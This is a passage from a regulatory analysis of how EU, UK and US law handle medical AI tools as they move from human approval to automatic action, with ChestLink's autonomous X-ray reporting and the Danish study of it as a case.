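| High-risk duties for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each country to have a regulatory sandbox, where makers test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind the maker or the hospital in the insulin example, although device law does. Makers and users of every AI system, including the network tool, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The omnibus made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

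The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. This criticism is largely fair for medical devices, because their makers must still comply with two overlapping laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws to a section of the AI Act where most of the act's rules don't apply directly, but the final text moved only machinery. More relief may follow, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where equivalent protection in a product law can replace AI Act requirements.

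The new dates also affect when a maker might choose to introduce automatic action. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same model. If a company started selling a dosing tool in 2027 with approval mode only and added automatic action in 2029, that would very likely be a significant change, and the whole AI Act would then apply. A competitor that had both modes certified in 2027, with the automatic one locked until a hospital met set conditions, could argue in 2029 that unlocking it did not change the design.

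The exemption therefore gives makers a reason to include automatic action early, before approval mode has produced any evidence. Notified bodies can limit the harm by refusing to certify an automatic mode without evidence for that mode. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What the proposed reform of device law would change

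In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform of device law. It would rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could qualify for a lower class, end the five-year limit on certificates, and relax some conditions for devices that hospitals build. It would also let a maker agree on a change control plan with a notified body, much as makers can with the FDA.

The final text would determine whether such a plan could cover removing human approval. A lower class for software would matter more for advisory tools than for closed-loop devices, which Rule 22 covers separately.

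The proposal would also move medical devices to the section of the AI Act that now covers machinery. The omnibus requires the Commission to copy the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, into machinery law, along with makers' duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It does not require the Commission to copy Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use AI systems. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, makers would keep most of their duties but hospitals would lose theirs, unless device law replaced them. That would be bad for staged deployment, because the hospital decides who watches the tool at night and when to suspend it.

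### ChestLink and the reporting of normal X-rays

In 2022, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a Class IIb certificate under the Medical Device Regulation with autonomy as its stated purpose. The software writes reports without a radiologist for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and it leaves all other images to people.

Oxipit planned to introduce ChestLink at each hospital in three steps. The software would first analyse the hospital's past X-rays to show how many reports it could have handled and what it would have missed. It would then report on new images while radiologists checked its work, and finally report alone. This closely follows the sequence from monitor-only mode to bounded automatic action, except that the first step uses old images instead of live ones.

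In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of those, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' original reports identified about 72%. ChestLink also cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, so it could have correctly taken over about 8% of all reports.

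ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, but about one in 13 of the reports it would have issued alone would have been wrong. It would have cleared 130 images, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal ones that it missed. The share of wrong reports was this high because most of the patients in the sample had something abnormal on their X-ray. In a clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, the same accuracy would make fewer than one report in 100 wrong. Operators should therefore begin with healthier patients, among whom the tool also saves the most work.

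The researchers classed only one of the 10 misses as critical, and the original reports had missed many more critical findings. The study was retrospective, so it could not measure delayed treatment or show how radiologists work when their list no longer includes easy cases. Neither the certificate nor the Danish results show how many hospitals have reached the third step.

### The United Kingdom

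Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device regulations still follow older EU directives that lack Rules 11 and 22. Some software that needs a notified body in the EU can therefore be in Class I under British rules. Britain also accepts devices with EU certificates for now, so many products sold there have already had the stricter assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

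In England, hospitals have a separate duty under a national safety standard, DCB0160, that suits staged deployment well. Organisations that deploy health software must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and they must revise the log and safety case when the system changes. Moving a dosing tool to automatic action would be such a change. Hospitals judge their own safety cases, so the standard's value depends on whether the safety officer can refuse an increase in the tool's autonomy that managers want.

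The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Makers work with the regulator and the health service on problems that existing rules handle poorly, such as how to detect false statements from a language model. The first group had five technologies, including a service for monitoring other AI tools after installation. Taking part does not give a maker approval to sell its product. The sandbox is useful because it helps the MHRA learn what evidence to ask for, but five products chosen for their novelty are a narrow basis for general rules.

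In September 2025 the government also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, a doctor and researcher in medical AI. The commission advises the MHRA on a new set of rules, including how to divide responsibility between makers, hospitals and clinicians. That division is central to staged deployment because someone must answer for the decision to remove the reviewer.

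### How each system treats a gradual increase in authority

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing approval from an insulin tool | Probably needs a new FDA review | Needs the notified body's approval; Rule 22 puts the result in Class III | Needs a new assessment if the change is significant |
| Steps planned in advance | Change control plan, within the intended use | Under the AI Act, a change planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification; device law has no formal plan yet | The MHRA has endorsed principles for change control plans |
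| Hospital's duties when the tool acts alone | Mainly reporting deaths and serious injuries | Article 26, from August 2028 | A revised safety case, in England |
| Network tool sold separately | Not a device | Neither a device nor high-risk | Not a device |

None of these systems certifies a tool for one stage at a time. The nearest equivalent is to authorise both modes at the start and let the instructions set conditions for unlocking automatic action. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will oblige hospitals to follow those instructions, so a hospital that unlocked automatic action before meeting those conditions would be breaking the law.
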